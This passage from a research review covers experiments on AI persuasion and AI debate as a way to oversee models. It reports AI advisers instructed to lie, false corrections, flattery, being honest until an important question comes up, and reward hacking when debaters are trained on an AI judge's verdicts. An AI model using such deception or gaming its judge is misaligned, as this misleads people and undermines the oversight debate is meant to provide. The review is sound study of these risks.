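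Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, so a study of ordinary questions is a useful comparison. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were assigned.

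People who worked alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 82% of the time. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that 45% of the time. The gap with Claude's arguments was about 37 points, slightly smaller than when people worked alone.

The table shows how much each persuader changed people's answers compared with working alone. The last two columns give the same changes as odds, because right and wrong answers started from different rates. The figures for the model DeepSeek v3 come from a follow-up study with a somewhat different set of questions and its own comparison group.

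| Persuader | Lift for right answers | Lift for wrong answers | Odds of choosing the right answer multiplied by | Odds of choosing the wrong answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points | 15.1 points | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Paid humans | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 points | 17.5 points | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Neither the two AI systems nor the human persuaders were clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. Claude and the humans were about equally persuasive in both directions, while DeepSeek was better at misleading people by both measures. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage over human persuaders, and deceptive debaters can use those words as easily as truthful ones.

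One result does favour honesty. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its rate for right answers didn't clearly change. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but the human persuaders did not. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. They seem to have noticed it was wrong and trusted it less. This effect requires a judge who knows some of the answers and meets the same persuader several times.

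An earlier experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), had people rate news headlines before and after an AI classified each one as true or false and explained why. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, it gave the reader something close to a false correction. Neither Claude in the quiz nor GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments was instructed to tell people that their true belief was a myth. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of both true and false headlines more than honest explanations did.

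This may reflect readers' starting points more than the power of false corrections. Someone who already believes a true headline has much more room to change when the AI disagrees than when it agrees. The study also measured how far ratings moved in either direction, so its measure of change included readers who reacted against the AI.

### Undecided people and no opponent

Costello and colleagues' experiments are the most direct comparison of honest and deceptive AI persuasion on the same claims, but they differ from the debates the three teaching techniques are meant for. The AI could argue in any way, so it may have named misconceptions or used analogies in some conversations. The researchers didn't vary these techniques, so the results can't show whether any of them helps one side more.

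Participants also heard only one speaker, as in consultancy, so nobody objected when the promoting AI invented a document or left out an important fact. They had less reason to be suspicious than the judge of a debate, because the consent form said only that some information might be inaccurate.

The most important difference is what people believed at the start. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways that would have confounded the comparison. But an undecided person has neither a firm misconception for an honest debater to correct nor a firm true belief for a deceptive one to attack. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people already very confident, so the near-tie in the conspiracy experiments may partly reflect who took part.

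## Does it matter what the judge already believes and whether answers are checked?

Costello and colleagues studied only undecided people. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that used questions with definite answers and also included people who were sure of a right or wrong answer.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. The questions included the canoe puzzle and the Monty Hall problem. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

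Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, and the AI advisers were allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A reliable adviser argued for the right answer in all four, an unreliable one argued for the wrong answer in all four, and a mixed one was right in two. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

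| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Saw the correct answer after each conversation? | Question in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, or a one-line hint | About half of them | The one they were most confidently right about |
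| 4 | 263 adults | GPT-5, or one of 123 other participants | Yes | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly |

Jones and colleagues measured persuader success, which is how often participants chose the adviser's answer after the conversation, and confidence change, which also captures people who moved only part of the way. Someone who goes from 80% sure of their own answer to 40% sure of the adviser's has moved 120 points on a scale from −100 to +100. The researchers halved this to get a confidence change of 60 points.

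Unsure people often switch without much persuasion, so the researchers estimated how often someone would switch by chance:

chance of switching = (100% − initial confidence) / 2

This gives 40% for someone who starts out 20% confident, but only 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident.

### Confidence protects true beliefs better than false ones

An adviser that has always been right may persuade people because of its record. To separate this from the effect of arguing for the truth, Jones and colleagues pooled only the conversations in which the adviser had no record yet or had one unrelated to whether its current answer was true. In 677 of these, an AI argued against the participant's answer. It succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 71% when it argued for a false one.

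Most of this 10-point truth advantage came from first conversations. Participants had been 90% confident on average in those, and the success rates were 82% and 60%. In fifth conversations, average confidence was 47% and the rates were 81% and 78%. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the truth advantage could vary with confidence.

| Initial confidence | People who were wrong, moved to the truth | People who were right, moved to an error | Truth advantage |
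|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The bottom row compares an honest correction, in which the adviser talks someone out of a confident mistake, with a false one, in which it talks someone out of a confident true belief. Greater confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade but made little difference to people who were wrong.

One possible reason is that people who are confidently right often know something that conflicts with a false explanation. Someone who understands why the water level falls in the canoe puzzle can notice that the deceptive adviser hasn't accounted for the canoe being lighter. People who are confidently wrong may have only an intuition, which a good explanation can replace.

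A strongly held misconception seems to be only slightly harder to correct than a weakly held one, which is encouraging for honest debaters. But based on the model's estimates, the AI would also talk people out of a confident true belief 60% of the time, usually within a couple of minutes.

The figures of 77% and 60% come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to before seeing the data. The planned test in the fourth experiment found a truth advantage, but it combined human and AI advisers. The exploratory analysis also can't show whether the AI benefited from arguing for the truth or from arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, since the two are usually the same for a language model.

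In 12 of the 677 conversations, the AI gave up its assigned answer. Without those conversations, the average truth advantage was no longer clearly different from chance, but the link with confidence became slightly stronger. This matters for debate because a debater who wants to win would not give up.

Even a 17-point truth advantage might not make judges much more accurate. Among the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Suppose that 100 people hold confident answers in these proportions, and an adviser argues against every one of them at the success rates in the bottom row:

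wrong answers corrected = 45 × 0.77 ≈ 35

right answers lost = 55 × 0.60 = 33

Afterwards 57 people are right, up from 55. The adviser is better at correcting errors than at causing them, but it has more true beliefs to attack than false ones to correct.

Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade about those subjects. People who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation higher they scored on a questionnaire. A willingness to work through an argument may therefore be more useful in a judge than a background in the subject, although the study relied on participants' own reports of their expertise.

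### What an explanation adds to an answer

In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Their responses show how far people will move towards an answer when nobody argues for it.

The table gives success rates in the first four rounds for participants who never saw the correct answers, counting only rounds in which the adviser disagreed with them.

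| | True answers | False answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
| Lift from conversation | 56 points | 16 points | 40 points |

Conversation helped both sides, but it raised the success rate by 40 points more for true answers than for false ones. It multiplied the odds of success by about 13 for true answers and by about 2 for false ones. The true answers can't have won just because they sounded better, since the hints would then have favoured them too.

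The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each adviser in this experiment was either always right or always wrong, so participants might have responded partly to earlier conversations. In the first conversation, the success rates were 65% for true answers and 59% for false ones, and the gap grew afterwards. In the second experiment, however, the rates were already 88% for true answers and 54% for false ones in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record.

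These participants had also been 87% confident on average, so the result may not apply to undecided judges. For confident judges, it is good evidence that explaining an answer can favour the truth. It doesn't show which kind of explanation was responsible, because the AI could use any kind of argument.

### Human advisers and GPT-5

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. In the last conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% of the time with false ones. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. The truth advantage was 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but the difference between these advantages could be due to chance, and GPT-5's advantage was only borderline statistically significant.

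GPT-5 beat the human advisers by 13 points when arguing for the truth and by 30 when arguing for a falsehood. If this difference is real, GPT-5's extra skill was more useful for deception.

Human advisers had particular trouble defending falsehoods they didn't believe. They had answered all the questions before the researchers assigned them a side. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may find it hard to make a good case for something they think is wrong, or feel uncomfortable doing it. An AI trained to win debates might have neither problem.

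Human advisers were also careless when they argued for the truth, making false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. They could argue for the right answer without understanding why it was right. One explained the behaviour of a helium balloon in an accelerating car by saying that helium defies gravity.

### How honest and deceptive advisers argued

Jones and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.5, to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. The AI advisers' odds of using mathematics were about 2.6 times as high when they argued for true answers as when they argued for false ones, and their odds of appealing to a general principle, such as a scientific law, were about 1.6 times as high. They were more likely to acknowledge the listener's view when they argued for false answers, for example by saying they understood why someone would think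 that. They made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for false answers.

The deceptive advisers acknowledged the listener's view more often than the honest ones did. Acknowledging a view is close to naming the belief, the first step of refutation framing. This didn't obviously help the deceptive advisers, since advisers who acknowledged the listener's view succeeded less often. But that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other tactics and for how much the listener resisted. Advisers may acknowledge a view more when the listener is defending it.

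The study came close to recording false corrections directly. The instructions for GPT-5.5 gave "That's a common misconception" as an example of misdirection when an adviser said it instead of addressing the issue. The researchers grouped misdirection with other misleading statements, such as leaving out important context. Advisers who made statements in this group had about 1.5 times the odds of success. However, the group is broad, and human raters often disagreed about what belonged in it, so this doesn't show that calling a true belief a misconception works.

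Mathematics didn't clearly predict success, even though the honest advisers used it more. Analogies didn't either, but the study defined them as comparisons with another subject, so it didn't test chains of intermediate cases. Flattery was the most consistent predictor. Advisers who complimented the listener in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, even after the researchers controlled for what the listener had said first. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference, but a deceptive debater can use it as easily as an honest one.

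### The sourdough question

One question in the study was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Participants had to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9.

Day 5 sounds right because 5 is half of 10. Stanford GSB, Stanford University's business school, describes a version about plants spreading over a lake and reports that fewer than 40% of people solved problems of this type. The correct answer is day 9, because a half-full jar needs only one more doubling. Working backwards gives the whole history:

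| Day | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the jar filled | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

On day 5 the jar is only about 3% full. If it had been half full then, it would have been full on day 6, and by day 10 the baker would have needed 16 jars.

On the sourdough question, GPT-4.5 abandoned the false answer in 54% of the conversations in which it was supposed to defend day 5. Across all questions, the AI advisers gave up in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. The sourdough question accounted for almost half of the conversations in which an adviser gave up, and 11 of the 30 questions had none.

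The false answer to the starter puzzle is hard to defend because the question contains everything needed to disprove it. A deceptive adviser can't deny that the starter doubles, and it contradicts itself as soon as it describes what happens on day 6. The arithmetic in the canoe puzzle is just as short, but the listener also has to accept that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, which a deceptive adviser can dispute without contradicting anything in the question.

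The AI's retreats don't show that the listeners had spotted the mistake. Across all questions, about a fifth of the retreats came in the AI's first message, before the listener could have argued much. In 14 cases, the AI corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer. GPT-4.5 seems to have sometimes reasoned its way to the correct answer despite its instructions.

A more disciplined deceiver might not do this. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, all held after the researchers had removed the sourdough question. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a falsehood. Against a debater like GPT-5, the judge or the opponent would have to do the calculation.

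They would also have to do it carefully, because an argument that contains numbers can look as if someone has checked it when nobody has. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. While arguing for the true answer, GPT-5 repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest on the shrunken Earth wrong, once putting it at 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04.

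### When someone checks the answers

Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation could learn whether to trust the adviser. The third experiment tested this in its fifth conversation, where every adviser, including the reliable one, argued that the participant's most confident true belief was wrong and that a false answer was right. All four figures below are therefore success rates for false corrections.

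| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Seeing the correct answers made people much more wary of an adviser that had always been wrong. But it also confirmed the previously reliable adviser's good record, which made that adviser's one false correction very effective. A deceiver could exploit this by being honest until an important question comes up.

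When participants didn't see the correct answers, the adviser's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The first two experiments showed the same pattern on questions people were unsure about. In the last conversation, reliable advisers succeeded 95% of the time and unreliable ones 61% when participants saw the correct answers, compared with 90% and 89% when they didn't.

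This is surprising because people without feedback had resisted false answers better than true ones in the earlier conversations. They often rejected a false argument without concluding that the adviser was untrustworthy. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to blame the adviser for disagreeing.

Participants were more cautious in Liu and colleagues' paid quiz, where Claude's overall success rate was 60.5% after people had firmly resisted one of its false arguments and 72.6% otherwise. Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, so their participants may have had less reason to keep track of who was misleading them.

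Other experiments suggest that payment helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people trick reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set up to get some right and others wrong. People who consulted the assistant rejected its wrong answers 20% of the time. This rose to 42%, still less than half, among people who earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These people also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately.

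In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people difficult questions with wrong AI advice and let them decline to answer. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people rely less on the advice, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI to consult.

A debate judge would probably learn less from a debater's record than these participants could from an adviser's. If the organisers assign sides at random, each debater defends the truth about half the time, like the mixed adviser. The judge then can't use a debater's record to predict whether that debater will be right in the next debate, and has to rely on the arguments.

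There is a hint that an uninformative record could help truthful advisers more than deceptive ones. In the first experiment, the truth advantage in confidence change was about 37 points larger for mixed advisers than for unreliable ones. Jones and colleagues had predicted this because an uninformative record might encourage people to think about each claim for themselves. But only 80 people took part in that comparison, and the experiment found no truth advantage overall.

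Feedback is also hardest to provide on the questions where debate would be most useful, those whose answers the judge can't check any other way. Judges could still practise on questions with known answers and be shown the answer after each debate. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned which adviser to distrust, but a debate judge would need to learn which arguments to distrust. The experiments didn't test whether people can learn that from feedback.

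## Does an opponent who can answer back give honesty an edge?

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, nobody warned participants when an adviser left something out, but in a debate the opponent can do so. An honest debater can point out, for example, that a rock dropped into a tank from the side was never in a canoe, or that a chain of ever-lighter rocks has reached pumice, which floats.

Irving and colleagues intended one exposed flaw to be enough to defeat an opponent, however many other arguments that opponent had made. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements once the other side reveals them. Both rules can help a deceptive debater who makes a sound argument look flawed. For example, if the honest debater gives a demonstration with a toy boat, the deceptive one can object that the boat is plastic, that the stone is the wrong shape or that the tank is too narrow.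 These details don't affect whether the water rises or falls, but a judge needs some physics to know that.

Irving and colleagues also hoped that neither debater would have to lie, because both could choose their answers and could even choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the false answer, so the judge always has a lie to detect.

### Two debaters, one myth each

Suppose a judge has to decide how the pool's water level changes when the 25-kilogram, 10-litre rock goes from the canoe to the bottom. The honest debater says it's a myth that the level rises, and explains that the rock displaces 25 litres of water when it is in the canoe but only 10 when it is on the bottom.

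The deceptive debater replies that the real myth is the one people half-remember from physics lessons. This debater claims that a 10-litre rock takes up 10 litres wherever it is, so it can never have pushed aside 25, and that the honest debater has passed off the rock's weight of 25 kilograms as a volume.

Each debater has now accused the other of believing a myth, given an explanation, and claimed to have found the other's mistake. The judge can't tell from the wording who is right, and the deceptive reply may even sound more careful, because confusing weight with volume is a real mistake.

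The honest debater can then ask whether the canoe sits equally low in the water with 10 litres of lead as with 10 litres of feathers. If the deceptive debater says yes, the judge knows that this is false. If the deceptive debater says no, they concede that a load's volume doesn't determine how much water the canoe pushes aside, and the objection fails.

This is how debate is supposed to work. The dispute has moved from a principle the judge may never have thought about to something the judge knows about boats. A lone adviser arguing for the false answer would have faced this question only if the judge had thought to ask it.

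But the honest debater also had to think of the question, and needed a second turn to ask it. The deceptive debater can still avoid answering, or start a new argument about whether the canoe was level. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable, as losing Go players do.

### When the judge starts on the wrong side

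The same paper suggests modelling a biased judge as someone who weighs evidence correctly but starts from the wrong beliefs. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the water rises, which means odds of 4 to 1 against the truth. Both debaters speak, and together their evidence is three times as likely if the water falls as if it rises. The judge should divide the odds by three:

odds against the truth after the debate = 4 / 3

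The judge is still 57% sure that the water rises, so the honest debater loses despite having clearly better evidence. To win, the honest debater would have needed evidence that favoured the truth by more than 4 to 1.

Starting beliefs also mattered most in an experiment with AI jurors. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had six AI models argue the false side of 23 factual disputes against Claude Opus 4.7, which argued the true side. Three jurors reported their beliefs before and after each debate. Their starting beliefs had about four times as much influence as the deceiver's incentives on whether they moved towards the falsehood. Whether the instructions prohibited or permitted manipulation mattered even less. The researchers used only disputes on which the jurors' average starting belief was between 35% and 65%, so none of the panels began with a strong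 misconception.

### What an opponent protects

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people with stronger views. They asked 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, which someone could get wrong despite correctly believing that masks work. GPT-4o argued either as a lone consultant or as both debaters. It had sources to cite, and judges could ask questions.

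Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among judges with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical judges. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 and 4.7 points, but these are debate's lead over consultancy. The lead was large for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Consultancy seemed to help sceptical judges, so debate's lead was smaller for them and could have been due to chance.

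Carro and colleagues used ten real scientific and technological achievements that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion. Their deceptive debaters often had to deny that the achievement had happened, which is close to a false correction. In one debate, the honest side cited Concorde to argue that the United States had held back an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The deceptive side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and claimed that there had never been reliable supersonic airliners.

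Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the debated question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the false answers sounded better to them. They finished only a little above 50%, and with 92 people the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The study's total of 507 people covers five experiments, so the main result rests on a much smaller group.

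The percentages published in both studies let us calculate how many judges changed their minds in each direction. The COVID-19 rows show numbers of sessions, not people, because each person judged several claims.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known achievements, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Little-known achievements, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
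| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

Debate did better than consultancy in both studies because far fewer people gave up true beliefs, not because it corrected more mistakes. An opponent therefore seems most useful as a defence against false corrections.

The consultancy rows include both honest and deceptive consultants, some of whom argued for what the judge already believed. Rahman and colleagues also reported these cases separately, which allows a fairer comparison. The first row below covers only consultants who disagreed with the judge.

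| | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone consultant | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| Debate | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Effect of adding an opponent | −30 points | −36 points | +6 points |

An honest opponent hurt the deceptive side 6 points more than a deceptive opponent hurt the honest side, but the margin of error is at least 15 points, so opponents may have hurt both sides equally. Even an equal effect would have made these judges more accurate. Since 63% of them were right before the debate, more of them could be persuaded out of a right answer than into one.

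This explanation doesn't work for Carro and colleagues' experiment, because most of the judges started out wrong. Debate still moved 19 judges to the truth and only 4 away from it. The experiment is smaller, but it is better evidence that an opponent can help the honest side and not just make people harder to persuade.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

A judge in a consultancy hears only the wrong side half the time, so it would be surprising if debate didn't do better. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure how much a procedure rewards an AI for telling the truth. Suppose a judge ends up giving an honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8, and would have given a lying AI's answer 0.6. Their score is

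log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29

which is a close relative of the truth advantage. It separates good supervision from good luck. A judge who believes whatever an AI chooses to say will often be right today, because current models usually choose the true answer, but that judge gives the AI no reason to be honest.

In a small test with 100 school maths problems and an AI judge, debate rewarded honesty more than any other procedure. Consultancy did worse than simply rewarding the AI for matching the judge's own answer. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking with the judge gave the consultant a chance to manipulate it.

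The value of an opponent also depends on how well the other side lies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after talking to a single human consultant. With AI speakers, the figures were 78% and 80%, so the opponent made no clear difference. But the AI consultants were poor liars. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for a false answer and 74% when it argued for a true one, and an opponent can't add much when judges can already spot the lies. Jones and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that lies are no longer usually this easy to spot.

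### Rhetoric on both sides

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave rhetorical devices to the honest side in some debates and to the deceptive side in others. A different team ran the paid quiz with Claude.

They took four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story. The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's later speeches using one of four devices:

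- anchoring, which here meant building the argument around facts from the opening speeches
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- professional-sounding jargon
- extra length

Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but no single device had a clear effect on its own.

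The published totals also allow a rough comparison of how much the devices helped each side. The side that was right convinced about 51% of readers in the plain debates and about 60% when it used a device. For the side that was wrong, the figures were about 49% and 57%. Both gains are 8 or 9 points, as they would be if the devices helped both sides equally. But only 72 people read a plain debate, so the difference between the gains could be off by roughly 25 points in either direction.

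None of the devices is a technique for correcting misconceptions, so these results may not apply to refutation framing or bridging analogies. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and moved none away. Unfiltered jargon or padding would probably have less effect.

A more important limitation here is that opponents never responded to the rhetorical devices. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so a debater could introduce a new fallacy without the opponent ever mentioning it. The experiment shows that hearing from a second speaker isn't enough to cancel out rhetoric, but it doesn't test what happens when that speaker objects to it.

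Only 30% of the 297 people who read a rewritten debate correctly identified, on their own, the side that used one of the devices. These readers were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% right, compared with 51%). This makes sense, because the side using the device was right about half the time, so distrusting it was as likely to hurt as to help. Spotting manipulation makes a judge more accurate only if deceptive debaters manipulate more than honest ones.

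About 49% of people who read a plain debate reported noticing bias, not much less than the 55% who did so when a device was present. Many judges may therefore agree with a deceptive debater who falsely accuses an honest opponent of trickery.

### Heel marks and large pockets

In the detective study, 242 of the participants explained their verdicts in a form the researchers could analyse. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

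In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom, and the thief's pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with only 4 of the other 16. Many judges who focused on opportunity to steal the necklace suspected a colonel whose coat had large pockets.

These results don't show that judges should look for physical evidence, because the researchers didn't tell anyone to do so and the pattern depends heavily on the story. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% compared with 76%). In the two hardest stories, only three people relied on it at all, so some of the overall gap exists because the easier stories had more physical evidence to cite. Relying on it didn't protect people from rhetoric either, since 69% of those who did so in a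 rewritten debate chose the side with the rhetorical device.

Liu and colleagues also report that readers were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But the speaking order never changed within a story, so this comparison is also between two stories and two others, and the difference could come from the stories themselves.

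### When the judge is an AI

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on the little-known achievements used in their study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Because the AI judges already knew most of the answers, they had fewer mistakes for debate to correct and more correct beliefs that it could undermine.

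To imitate judges with misconceptions, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic and others to hold the true one. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and falling from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. However, a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions rather than holding a misconception.

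Using several judges improved human judgments more than AI judgments. The researchers put people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The share of groups whose majority was right rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting the human judges discuss the debate added nothing. Having three or seven AI judges vote produced no clear improvement.

Discussion between AI judges could even lead them away from the truth. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong answer 9% of the time. In panels that combined different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong answer 28% of the time. An honest debater who persuades only some of the judges may therefore do better with a more varied panel.

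### Debaters who believe what they argue

Jones and colleagues' human advisers had trouble defending falsehoods they didn't believe. AI debaters may have a similar weakness. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The models then debated one another, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own.

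This should help the honest side if debaters' beliefs are mostly true, but it would help the wrong side when a debater is sincerely mistaken, as Gilovich and colleagues were about the hot hand.

The evidence for AI debate is indirect, though, because the questions had no right answers and the only judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. It may have shared the debaters' opinions, in which case they would have done better when defending their own views because the judge already agreed, not because belief made them more convincing.

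The quality of the arguments is also evidence against honesty having an edge. When a version of GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed, it rated the ones that models had written against their own views as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. A judge can't assume that the better-written case comes from the debater who believes it, and training debaters to win might remove any disadvantage they have when arguing against their own views.

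The same experiments cast doubt on Irving and colleagues' hope that debaters who can choose their answers will choose the truth. When the models learned that the judge probably disagreed with them, they often chose to argue for the judge's view instead of their own. If the judge has a misconception, both debaters might see an advantage in defending it.

### Rival corrections side by side

No experiment on AI debate appears to have given refutation framing, a staged prediction or a bridging analogy to the honest side in some debates and the deceptive side in others. Rahman and colleagues did record which tactics their AI speakers chose. With mainstream judges, consultants offered an alternative explanation, which resembles the last step of refutation framing, on 35% of claims when arguing for the wrong answer and 25% when arguing for the right one. With sceptical judges, the figures were 30%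 and 29%. Deceptive consultants therefore used this tactic at least as often as honest ones, but the researchers didn't vary it, so its effect on each side is unknown.

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a contest between true and false corrections. They built a system in which several AI agents look up evidence and debate whether a claim is misinformation. People then read the transcript as a correction. When the system reached the right verdict, its transcripts were about as persuasive as corrections by human experts. But its explanations could strengthen people's misconceptions when the verdict was wrong, even if an accurate human explanation appeared alongside.

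Putting an accurate correction next to a mistaken one therefore doesn't reliably cancel out the mistake. A debater, unlike a separate explanation, can quote the mistaken correction and show where it goes wrong. Researchers could test how much this helps by adapting Liu and colleagues' design, replacing the rhetorical devices with refutation framing and letting the opponent write a new reply to it. They would also need some judges who firmly believed the truth and others who firmly believed the falsehood, so that each side had a real belief to correct.

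## What happens when debaters are trained to win over an AI judge?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments don't train the debaters and only measure whether they help a judge. When debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts, they use winning techniques more often, whether or not those techniques help the judge find the truth.

### The verdict as a reward

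In each round of training, two copies of a model debate a question, a judge picks the winner, and the training algorithm makes the winner's behaviour more likely and the loser's less likely. The judge is usually another AI model, because training requires more debates than people can read. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

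Suppose honest debaters win 60% of debates before training (odds of 1.5 to 1), and the debaters then discover refutation framing. The table shows how often the honest side would win in two invented cases, assuming the effects on the two sides multiply.

| Effect of the technique | Nobody uses it | Only the honest side | Only the deceptive side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles either side's odds | 60% | 75% | 43% | 60% |
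| Triples the honest side's odds, doubles the deceptive side's | 60% | 82% | 43% | 69% |

In both cases, each side does better with the technique whatever its opponent does, so both learn it in training. The last column shows the result. If the technique helps both sides equally, the judge is no more accurate than before, but if it helps the honest side more, accuracy rises to 69%. That is well short of the 82% an experimenter would see by giving the technique only to honest debaters.

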